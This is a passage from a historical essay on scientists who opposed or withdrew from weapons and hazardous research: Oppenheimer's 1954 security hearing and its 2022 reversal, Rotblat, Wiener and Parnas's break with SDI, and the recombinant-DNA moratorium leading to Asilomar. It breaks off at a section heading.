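Teller was the best-known hostile witness. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he assumed that Oppenheimer was loyal but called his actions "confused and complicated". He said he would "feel personally more secure" if public matters were in other hands. Teller later recalled that he had meant to clear Oppenheimer until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's secret testimony just before Teller testified. This is Teller's account, and he had wanted Oppenheimer's influence reduced for years. Scientists at Los Alamos later shunned Teller for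 his testimony, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### The votes

The board voted two to one on 27 May against restoring the clearance. Gray and Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but they gave four reasons for denial: serious disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb, and a lack of candour at the hearing.

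The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) made the final decision on 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to end, voting four to one against him. Three commissioners based their opinion on "fundamental defects in his 'character'", by which they mainly meant lies to security officers, and on his continuing contact with Communists, including two meetings with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953.

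Thomas Murray agreed that Oppenheimer should be denied clearance, but not with the majority's reasons. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules and concluded that Oppenheimer had been disloyal. The physicist Henry Smyth, author of the government's 1945 account of the bomb project, voted to restore the clearance. In his dissent, Smyth (1954) considered the Chevalier incident inexcusable, but it was eleven years old and Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. Smyth thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, and years of surveillance had produced no sign that he ever had.

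| | Clearance | Main reason | View of his hydrogen bomb advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan (board) | Deny | Disregard for security, susceptibility to influence, hydrogen bomb conduct, lack of candour | He should have supported the programme enthusiastically after Truman's decision |
| Evans (board) | Restore | Loyal, with fewer suspect friends than when the Commission cleared him in 1947 | He "did not hinder" the bomb |
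| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell (Commission) | Deny | Defects of character and Communist associations | He was entitled to his opinion |
| Murray (Commission) | Deny | Disloyal, because he disregarded security rules | His judgment was wrong, but this was no ground for denial |
| Smyth (Commission) | Restore | No sign that he had ever revealed a secret | The evidence did not support the charges |

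### How his advice became evidence about his motives

Oppenheimer's opponents usually treated his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as evidence about his honesty and loyalty, rather than as an offence in itself. Before he wrote to the FBI, Borden had commissioned a long history of the hydrogen bomb programme that named Oppenheimer as a main cause of delay. Nichols listed the 1949 advice among allegations that raised questions about Oppenheimer's "veracity, conduct and even your loyalty". He also quoted the committee's estimate of a better than even chance of success beside the charge that Oppenheimer had called the bomb unfeasible, which made an honest statement of uncertainty look like deceit.

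Oppenheimer's influence over others also counted against him. Time quotes a Berkeley witness who said that he dominated the committee so completely that its views were essentially his. The witness also expressed worry about Oppenheimer's judgment as a security risk. But Fermi and Rabi had written their own statement in 1949 and were capable of forming their own views.

Gray and Morgan rejected the most serious of the hydrogen bomb charges. They found that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision, refused to cooperate, or urged others to stay away. They still faulted him for failing to show "enthusiastic support" and for not telling other scientists that he had dropped his opposition. They believed the project would have moved faster with his enthusiasm. This is doubtful for the period before 1951, because more effort would have gone into the design that Teller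 and Ulam replaced. However, more people working on the problem might have found the better design sooner.

The two men also suspected that Oppenheimer had used his standing as a scientist to promote views that weren't technical. Time quotes their concern that his convictions on military policy were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". The description fits the 1949 report, which mixed physics with ethics and strategy. But the committee stated its moral reasons openly, and the Commission had asked it what to do about the super as well as whether it would work.

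The Commission's majority wrote that neither they nor the board had given weight to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with the board's third reason. The majority then used an episode from that debate against his character. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer before the October meeting that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the super but could not conclude that the country should not make one. Oppenheimer left this out of the committee's report and later called the committee "surprisingly unanimous". Until Robb produced the letter at the hearing, Oppenheimer testified that he had not known Seaborg's view.

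Oppenheimer should have told the Commission about Seaborg's letter, because it showed that one of the nine advisers leaned toward developing the hydrogen bomb. The majority treated the omission as dishonesty, but Smyth found it hard to see what Oppenheimer could have gained by hiding a letter that he later handed over in his files. Smyth also noted that Seaborg had expected to reach conclusions only after discussion, and had not objected when the committee reviewed its advice in December 1949.

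Murray addressed the question of motive most clearly. He wrote that the government could demand a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. He thought Oppenheimer had been wrong about the bomb and had no special authority on morality, but that a scientist had every right to raise moral doubts.

Seven other men gave much the same advice in 1949, two of them in stronger terms, and kept the government's trust. By 1954 Conant was the US High Commissioner in Germany, DuBridge chaired a government science advisory committee and Rabi chaired Oppenheimer's old committee. So the advice alone was not enough to ruin an adviser. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because he also had a past that his opponents could use. The Commission had cleared him in 1947 knowing most of it, but his advice gave his opponents a reason to use it against him.

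The loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 is weak evidence of whether he was sincere when he advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He could hardly have foreseen the loss, so he did not knowingly risk it by speaking.

### The order of 2022

On 16 December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". *Thoughts on the H-Bomb Decision, Oppenheimer's Loyalty/Security Hearing* (Mason, 2024) reprints a letter about the case that Los Alamos directors had sent her in April 2022.

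The order did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), Granholm spoke more warmly of his loyalty than the order did. But loyalty was not the only test in 1954. Eisenhower's 1953 rules required that employing someone be "clearly consistent" with national security, and even Groves, who defended Oppenheimer, testified that he probably could not clear him under the new standard. A fair board might still have ruled against Oppenheimer over the Chevalier incident, or it might equally have agreed with Smyth, who had read the same files.

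### Whether the hearing silenced other scientists

Many scientists expected the case to make advisers timid. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) describes how the governing council of the American Physical Society prepared one statement in case Oppenheimer won and another in case he lost. The council issued one of them on 12 June 1954, warning that a scientist who feared later punishment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer, asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later measure his enthusiasm.

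Scientists continued to speak out in public. At Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory whose staff depended on security clearances, 494 people signed a petition supporting Oppenheimer (Jaeggli, 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*). The Federation of American Scientists also protested.

They also continued to serve as advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1954) met on 27 May, the day the board reported, with Rabi in the chair. Those present included Buckley, who had signed the majority statement in 1949, and Eugene Wigner, who had signed the Szilard petition. The committee met again in New Mexico from 12 to 15 July, two weeks after the Commission's decision, according to the minutes of its forty-first meeting (1954). At a meeting after the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, the chairman told members that the explosion had far exceeded the expected maximum of 8 megatons.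 The committee's minutes also record that the fallout had raised "very serious problems".

These records show that scientists kept advising the government, but they cannot settle whether advisers held back their views or refused to serve, as the Physical Society had feared. The minutes list only who attended and some of what they said. The committee's subjects did change, from advising the government not to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949 to discussing test results, fallout and limits on explosions in Nevada in 1954. But Truman had settled the question of whether to pursue the bomb four years before the hearing, so the change is weak evidence that the hearing frightened anyone.

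## Builders who quit or refused: Rotblat, Wiener and Parnas

Joseph Rotblat, Norbert Wiener and David Parnas each stopped helping a weapons project because they objected to it. Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in December 1944, seven months before the first atomic test. Wiener, a mathematician, refused in 1947 to share a wartime paper with a scientist who was working on guided missiles. Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised on computers for an American missile defence. The scientists who signed the Szilard petition, by contrast, had protested without leaving, and Oppenheimer lost his clearance against his will. Leaving by choice looks like better evidence of sincerity because people who do it can foresee the sacrifice, but it can also deprive them of the access that makes a warning useful.

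### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Rotblat moved from Warsaw to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. His wife Tola was too ill to travel and stayed in Poland, where she died during the war. He followed Chadwick to Los Alamos early in 1944, hoping that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 where General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned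 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, which removed his reason for working on the bomb, and he asked to leave.

Rotblat also tried to explain why others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

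When Chadwick passed on the request, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick file of spying allegations against Rotblat. It described a plan for him to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file was correct that Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The rest was easy to refute, because the agents had recorded conversations on dates when they could not have happened. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. According to a 2005 obituary in The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the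 train to New York.

So Rotblat's departure warned nobody. His colleagues heard a false explanation, and the public did not learn the real one for forty years.

### How reliable is his account?

Historians have since found his story less simple than he told it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises the argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit a Communist colleague in Paris, and Chadwick could ease the tension by removing foreigners from his team. Rotblat himself wrote that he had left personal elements out of his account, and that this did not mean they were unimportant.

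In a comment on Wellerstein's post, the historian Stan Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed about eight months after hearing Groves's remark. Rotblat told an interviewer in 1998 that he had doubted from the start that Germany could finish a bomb, but could not rule out a shortcut. He also told The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked him but had not made him leave. That fits the essay, which gives the news about Germany as his deciding reason. Other details of his account may be less reliable, because *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers contradict parts of it.

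Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". That seems fair, since Chadwick's diplomatic problem may explain why Rotblat got permission so easily but does not show that he wanted to stay. However, the evidence for his motives comes largely from what he recalled decades later, when he was a well-known campaigner against nuclear weapons.

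### Pugwash

After the war Rotblat helped found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and organised its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy. He became much better known after the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, which dropped radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat. A Japanese scientist gave him an analysis showing that about 60% of the dust consisted of rare-earth isotopes, which fission produces. Rotblat worked out that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission rather than fusion, and that the bomb was far more powerful than he had said on television. He published this despite official opposition, just as the British cabinet was secretly deciding to build such weapons. He used no inside information, so other physicists could check his reasoning.

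In 1955 Rotblat signed a manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell against nuclear war. It led to a conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, at the invitation of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences became one of the few places where Soviet and Western scientists could discuss nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Former Manhattan Project colleagues of Rotblat's who had stayed until the bomb was ready also took part.

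Pugwash's effect on arms control is hard to isolate because some participants also advised their governments, but one idea can be traced fairly well. At a conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few on Soviet territory. On this point Pugwash influenced the negotiations more than the resulting test ban treaty of 1963, which left underground testing legal and so did not need the stations. Times Higher Education's review of Brown's biography, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience*, describes the organisation as sometimes poorly led but supports the Nobel committee's choice.

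Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Holdren's *Retrospective* quotes the citation, which honours their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs" and eventually to eliminate such arms. Rotblat had campaigned for decades, mostly before the public knew why he had left Los Alamos.

### Wiener's refusal

Unlike Rotblat, Wiener refused in public. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had worked during the war on control and communication, including how machines correct their own movements through feedback. A scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

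Scholars normally gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this was no longer always harmless. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting Americans. To avoid taking part in bombing defenceless people, he had to consider who received his ideas.

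He saw that this made him a censor, although in the same letter he attacked military secrecy as a threat to science. He answered that he would "not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". This is consistent as a rule for one person's conscience but less attractive as a rule for science, since each researcher would decide privately who could be trusted with what.

Part of his forecast was wrong, because guided missiles also became weapons against aircraft, ships and tanks, and some protect civilians. He was closer to the truth about intercontinental missiles with nuclear warheads, which threaten whole cities, although nobody has yet fired one in war.

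Wiener conceded in the letter that the company could still request the paper from the government, which owned it, and that his refusal was only a protest "pro forma". He was glad the paper was hard to find because that gave him an occasion to raise the issue. He also said he did not expect to publish future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide how to respond to similar requests.

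The Trotskyist writer James Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility". He thought that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had attacked it with better logic.

Wiener soon came close to agreeing. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book on control and communication, he wrote that scientists could not really suppress the new techniques, and that trying would leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers (Wiener, 1948). He thought it better to help the public understand where the work was heading, and to do research far from war and exploitation.

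A refusal can stop a project if nobody else has the knowledge to do the work, but if a hundred people have it, one refusal causes only a short delay unless many of the others join in. Wiener's paper was already in government files, so withholding it could hardly slow the missile programme. He could still hope to persuade others by refusing openly, but the United States had no trouble finding people to build its missiles.

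### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". It was meant to use sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Computers would have to detect an attack, calculate the paths of the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

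Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the programme's office invited him in May 1985 to join an advisory panel on this software for $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays. He was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military because he had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had worked on software for military aircraft. The New York Times (1985) reported that he was still advising the Navy.

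Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software fails more often than bridges. In most traditional engineering, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can calculate safe limits. A large program has an enormous number of states, and one wrong step can have any effect. Programmers cannot examine every state, so they come to trust a program mainly by using it and correcting the errors they find.

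He then argued that SDI would have no such opportunity:

1. Programmers have to make assumptions about the targets. The Soviet Union would keep the characteristics of its warheads and decoys secret and could change them on the day of the attack.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, since that would take a large nuclear attack. Even small changes to the software of a military aircraft require tests on the ground and in the air.
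3. Nobody could repair the program in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to correct errors, but a missile battle would be over too quickly.
4. So even if the software happened to be correct, the country would have no good grounds for believing it.

The attack would make this worse by destroying some of the computers and communication links, and nobody could predict which. The computers would also have to finish their calculations by strict deadlines, but the number of calculations would depend on what the enemy launched.

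In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that a government that did not trust its missile defense would keep its nuclear missiles as a deterrent, and that SDI therefore could not achieve the purpose Reagan had given it.

Parnas also considered several possible remedies, including artificial intelligence and mathematical proof. The artificial intelligence of 1985 consisted largely of rules copied from human experts, and he considered such programs even less predictable than ordinary ones. Proofs covered only small programs, and the ones he had seen were all well under 500 lines. Proofs now cover far larger programs, but they still show only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas also objected that the specification for SDI would rest on guesses about the enemy.

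### The panel's reply

The first replies disputed Parnas's confidence more than his reasoning. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* quoted another panel member, Charles Seitz, who was not convinced that the software was "either feasible or infeasible". Others thought Parnas had judged an unfinished idea too soon. In a July letter, John McCarthy (1985), a founder of artificial intelligence research, accused critics like Parnas of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. An official of the programme told The New York Times that simulations could test the system. Simulations can find many errors, but a simulated attack contains only the tricks its programmers have thought of.

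In December, Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) gave the panel's full answer. It concluded that technology that could be developed "within the next several years" could produce suitable software, provided the programme chose the right overall design. The panel harshly criticised the designs that contractors had shown it, which it considered infeasible because the software would be too complicated and impossible to test adequately. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory costing less than 5% of the total.

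Instead, the panel proposed many small battle groups of satellites that could fight with little central direction. It estimated that close coordination improved performance by only about 20% and caused many of the difficulties. It expected the software to contain errors, so it wanted a system that could tolerate them. It agreed with Parnas that a full test was impossible, but pointed out that America's nuclear missiles could not be fully tested either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can estimate how many would hit in a war, since one failure does not usually cause another. A defence made of nearly independent parts might allow the same kind of estimate.

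This was a good answer to the problem of size, but it depends heavily on failures being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 warheads face three layers of defence, and each layer lets through 20% of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 8 warheads get through all three. If the 200 that pass the first layer do so because of a decoy that also fools the other two, all 200 get through. An enemy would look for such a weakness, and tests of separate groups would not reveal a trick that nobody had foreseen.

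The two sides also applied different standards. Parnas asked whether the country could trust the shield enough to stop relying on nuclear retaliation. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought a later system could leave Soviet planners unable to count on a successful attack. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz replied to Parnas and another critic that their report covered technical and management questions and that proposing national policy had not been their job. But the technical questions depended on the policy, because an engineer cannot judge whether software is good enough without knowing what it is for.

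Parnas and Seitz debated the question at MIT later in 1985. Bowyer, who used recordings of the debate to teach engineering students, judged in *“Star Wars” Revisited* (2002) that Parnas's argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. In Bowyer's simplified version, Parnas said that nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that somebody could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel, whose report did discuss testing, but Parnas had the better case against the shield Reagan had promised. In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found a significant probability that software problems would make such a defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this conclusion.

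### What became of the programme

The United States never built Reagan's shield. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and prioritised defences against shorter-range missiles. Since 2004 the United States has kept a small number of interceptors ready in Alaska and California against a limited attack, such as one from North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, later called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space.

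Parnas can take only limited credit for the end of SDI. Cost, unproven weapons and the end of the Cold War were reasons enough to give it up. His central claim, that nobody could trust the system, remains untested because it was never built. Bowyer mentions the argument that Soviet efforts to respond to SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, a defence of the programme that does not depend on its software. Even if that is true, it does not show that the shield would have worked.

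### What they gave up and what they gained

Rotblat took the greatest personal risk, since the authorities already suspected him of spying. But leaving the bomb project did not ruin his career. Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having him back in Liverpool, where he revived the physics department and helped plan a new particle accelerator. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme, so he broke with weapons work less completely than the essay suggests.

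Rotblat suffered more for a later decision. He had decided in 1945 to use his knowledge for medicine, and in 1949 he applied for a post at a London medical college. Chadwick warned him that if he took it, the Royal Society would never elect him a fellow. He took the post anyway, and the society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86.

Wiener gave up little by withholding one paper, and he kept his professorship. His promise about future publications could have been a greater sacrifice, because so much of his field had military uses. By refusing publicly, he reached a national audience.

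Parnas gave up the panel's fee and told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his professional reputation on SDI's failure. His career did not visibly suffer. *Curriculum Vitae* lists a professorship at Queen's University in Canada from 1986 and, in 1987, the Norbert Wiener Award from Computing Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had sponsored the MIT debate. He later became deputy chairman of the Canadian Pugwash Group. Many academics opposed SDI, so he could have expected some approval for resigning. Unlike some people who later resigned from AI companies, none of the three had company shares at stake.

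Parnas thought the people who stayed had a conflict of interest. He wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that people had told him privately that the software was impossible but the money might pay for good research. He did not name them, so nobody can check the second claim. The first has some support, since the panel recommended new simulators, a research network and further studies, all of which would employ computer scientists. But its members also told the programme's director that his contractors' designs would not work, which they probably would not have done if they were anxious to please him.

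His resignation mattered most for the publicity it brought. Other scientists, including the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe, already opposed SDI, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit after the programme hired him. By September 1985 his letter and essays were in the files of the White House's National Security Council staff, according to the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*. Szilard's petition had never reached the White House. The panel members who stayed reached officials more directly. In February 1986 the SDI office circulated their report and endorsed its finding that managing the battle was potentially the programme's hardest problem. The office did not adopt Parnas's conclusion that no amount of research would make the software trustworthy.

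## The recombinant-DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Rotblat, Wiener and Parnas each refused alone, and others carried on the work without them. In July 1974 eleven American biologists acted together, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on those rules. The feared epidemics never came, and people still disagree about whether the scientists were prudent, alarmist or mainly anxious to keep politicians out of their laboratories.

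### The tumour-virus experiment

Around 1970, molecular biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes and joining the pieces. To copy a joined piece, they could attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that replicates inside a bacterium separately from the main chromosome. One bacterium can become 100 billion in a day, and the plasmid multiplies with it. Researchers usually worked with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which they knew better than any other organism and which also lives in the human gut.

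Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the monkey virus SV40 to study how genes work in mammals. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, so many people had antibodies to it. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to put SV40 genes into E. coli.

Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes could settle in people's intestines and spread. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack's description of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". (Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he is partly judging his own policy.)

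Berg at first thought the call was outrageous, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast that includes old recordings of him. But after talking to colleagues, he could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. He would have accepted the risk for himself, but did not think he had the right to impose it on the people around him. Late in 1971 he shelved the plan to put the virus's genes into bacteria.

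Mertz has given two accounts of her part. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025), a study in the *Journal of the History of Biology*, draws on a 1977 interview in which she said she had wanted nothing more to do with the project, and that society should decide whether such discoveries were for its benefit. On the podcast she remembered being upset by a decision that was "above my pay grade". The two accounts are compatible if she had doubts but was also sorry to lose a good experiment. By June 1972 she had made molecules that might have let her be the first to clone a gene, or copy it in bacteria. She sterilised them instead. Other scientists soon cloned genes first, so Berg's group lost its lead by holding back, which is good evidence that Berg was sincere.

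In January 1973 Berg and others held a smaller meeting at Asilomar on the safety of tumour viruses. The experts found no proven case of a known virus causing cancer in humans, and no sign that the contaminated vaccine had changed cancer rates. A Yale researcher argued that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research. He later became one of the moratorium's harshest critics.

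### The call for a moratorium

In 1972 Mertz and her Stanford colleague Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that any two pieces cut with it join easily. The earlier method needed six enzymes, which probably no other laboratory had. The new one needed two, and Mertz thought a bright high-school student could manage it. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and E. coli copied the combined plasmid.

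Boyer described this work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, those still present decided in about half an hour to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study and to publish their request. Singer and Söll's letter appeared in *Science* in September, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

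By October another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had put frog DNA into E. coli with Cohen and Boyer, and the bacteria copied it. Berg learned of the experiment only afterwards. It suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene, dangerous or useful. Some scientists were also requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes Berg as "really shocked".

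Berg met six other scientists at MIT on 17 April 1974. As Berg remembered it, the geneticist Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of work:

- **Type 1:** making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins.
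- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The moratorium covered only these two types of experiment, though people often remember it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research. The signers asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Morrow had done, but did not ask them to stop. They also called for guidelines from the NIH and an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would delay worthwhile research.

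The eleven signers had different reasons. Cohen and Boyer had not been at the April meeting. According to one history that Fredrickson cites, Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended, feared that the committee would single out his field, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the committee's. If this is right, Cohen's signature is weaker evidence of alarm than Berg's.

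No violations of the moratorium are known. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. Most molecular biologists relied on public grants, and in France the government agency that reviewed grants imposed a similar moratorium. The signers were among the best-known people in the field. Some colleagues agreed readily. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter restrictions. The request was also easy to accept because it covered two kinds of experiments and came with the promise of a meeting within months.

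Others resented the statement. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wished the Americans had presented it "less pompously". He was annoyed partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from it, which made it appear to ban research he had done for years.

### Who came to Asilomar

Berg chose the participants for the main conference, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, counts 82 American scientists, 52 from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers, including himself, besides the organisers. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the conference ended. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, and few had handled dangerous germs. A handful worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric.

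Neither Pollack nor Mertz is on the list of participants that Fredrickson prints, although the discussion had begun with them. The organisers considered Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz at MIT and belonged to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists. He proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. Two histories agree that Berg did invite Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, a leading member of the same group, who did not come. Dworkin suggests that the critics may have stayed away on purpose, because attending would have given legitimacy to a decision they expected to go against them.

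Science for the People sent an open letter instead. Those who signed it, including Beckwith and Signer, did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on the third morning, but the conference never formally discussed it.

David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses of the new methods from discussion. He also told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. This was an exaggeration, since a British working party had reported to Parliament on the same problem the month before.

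### Three days of argument

Three working groups had prepared reports. The group on plasmids, under Richard Novick, proposed a long and cautious classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, worried that its recommendations would become law. Anderson asked which members had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed since he signed the call for the moratorium six months earlier.

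The virus group had misunderstood its deadline and wrote its two-page report at the conference. It thought the National Cancer Institute's existing rules were adequate for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, dissented and wanted the work to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the whole group signed an amended report that endorsed safer carriers as well as protective laboratories.

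The third group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. It assigned the highest class of hazard to all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an organism's DNA into bacteria. Its members were especially worried about mammalian DNA, which might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The classification dismayed researchers because very few laboratories were secure enough for such experiments.

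Fredrickson describes specialists who feared having their field restricted by strangers. Stanley Falkow, who served on the plasmid group, later complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. So there was self-interest at Asilomar, but it mostly set one group of scientists against another.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, did the most to find a compromise. He championed "biological containment", which meant crippling the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This gave cautious participants a real safeguard and impatient ones hope of resuming work sooner. A few virus specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier on paper.

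### The lawyers' evening

Apart from a short talk on the first afternoon, the organisers left law and public policy to the third evening, when three lawyers had 20 minutes each. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would want a say. Alexander Capron criticised them for avoiding the policy questions they had come to settle.

Dworkin made the greatest impression by explaining that the scientists might be sued and held liable if their work injured a technician or a member of the public. He also discussed the government's authority over workplace safety and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on recombinant DNA research. He recalled that the scientists found all this "novel, shocking, and frightening", though lawyers would have found it elementary. He advised them to err on the side of strictness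 in regulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control.

The organisers spent most of that night drafting the conference statement, and several told Dworkin the next day that the lawyers had strongly influenced it. Dworkin probably isn't the best judge of his own influence, but Fredrickson also writes that the session made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Fear of lawsuits and legislation, though a less noble motive than concern for public health, probably made the rules stricter.

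### The statement and the vote

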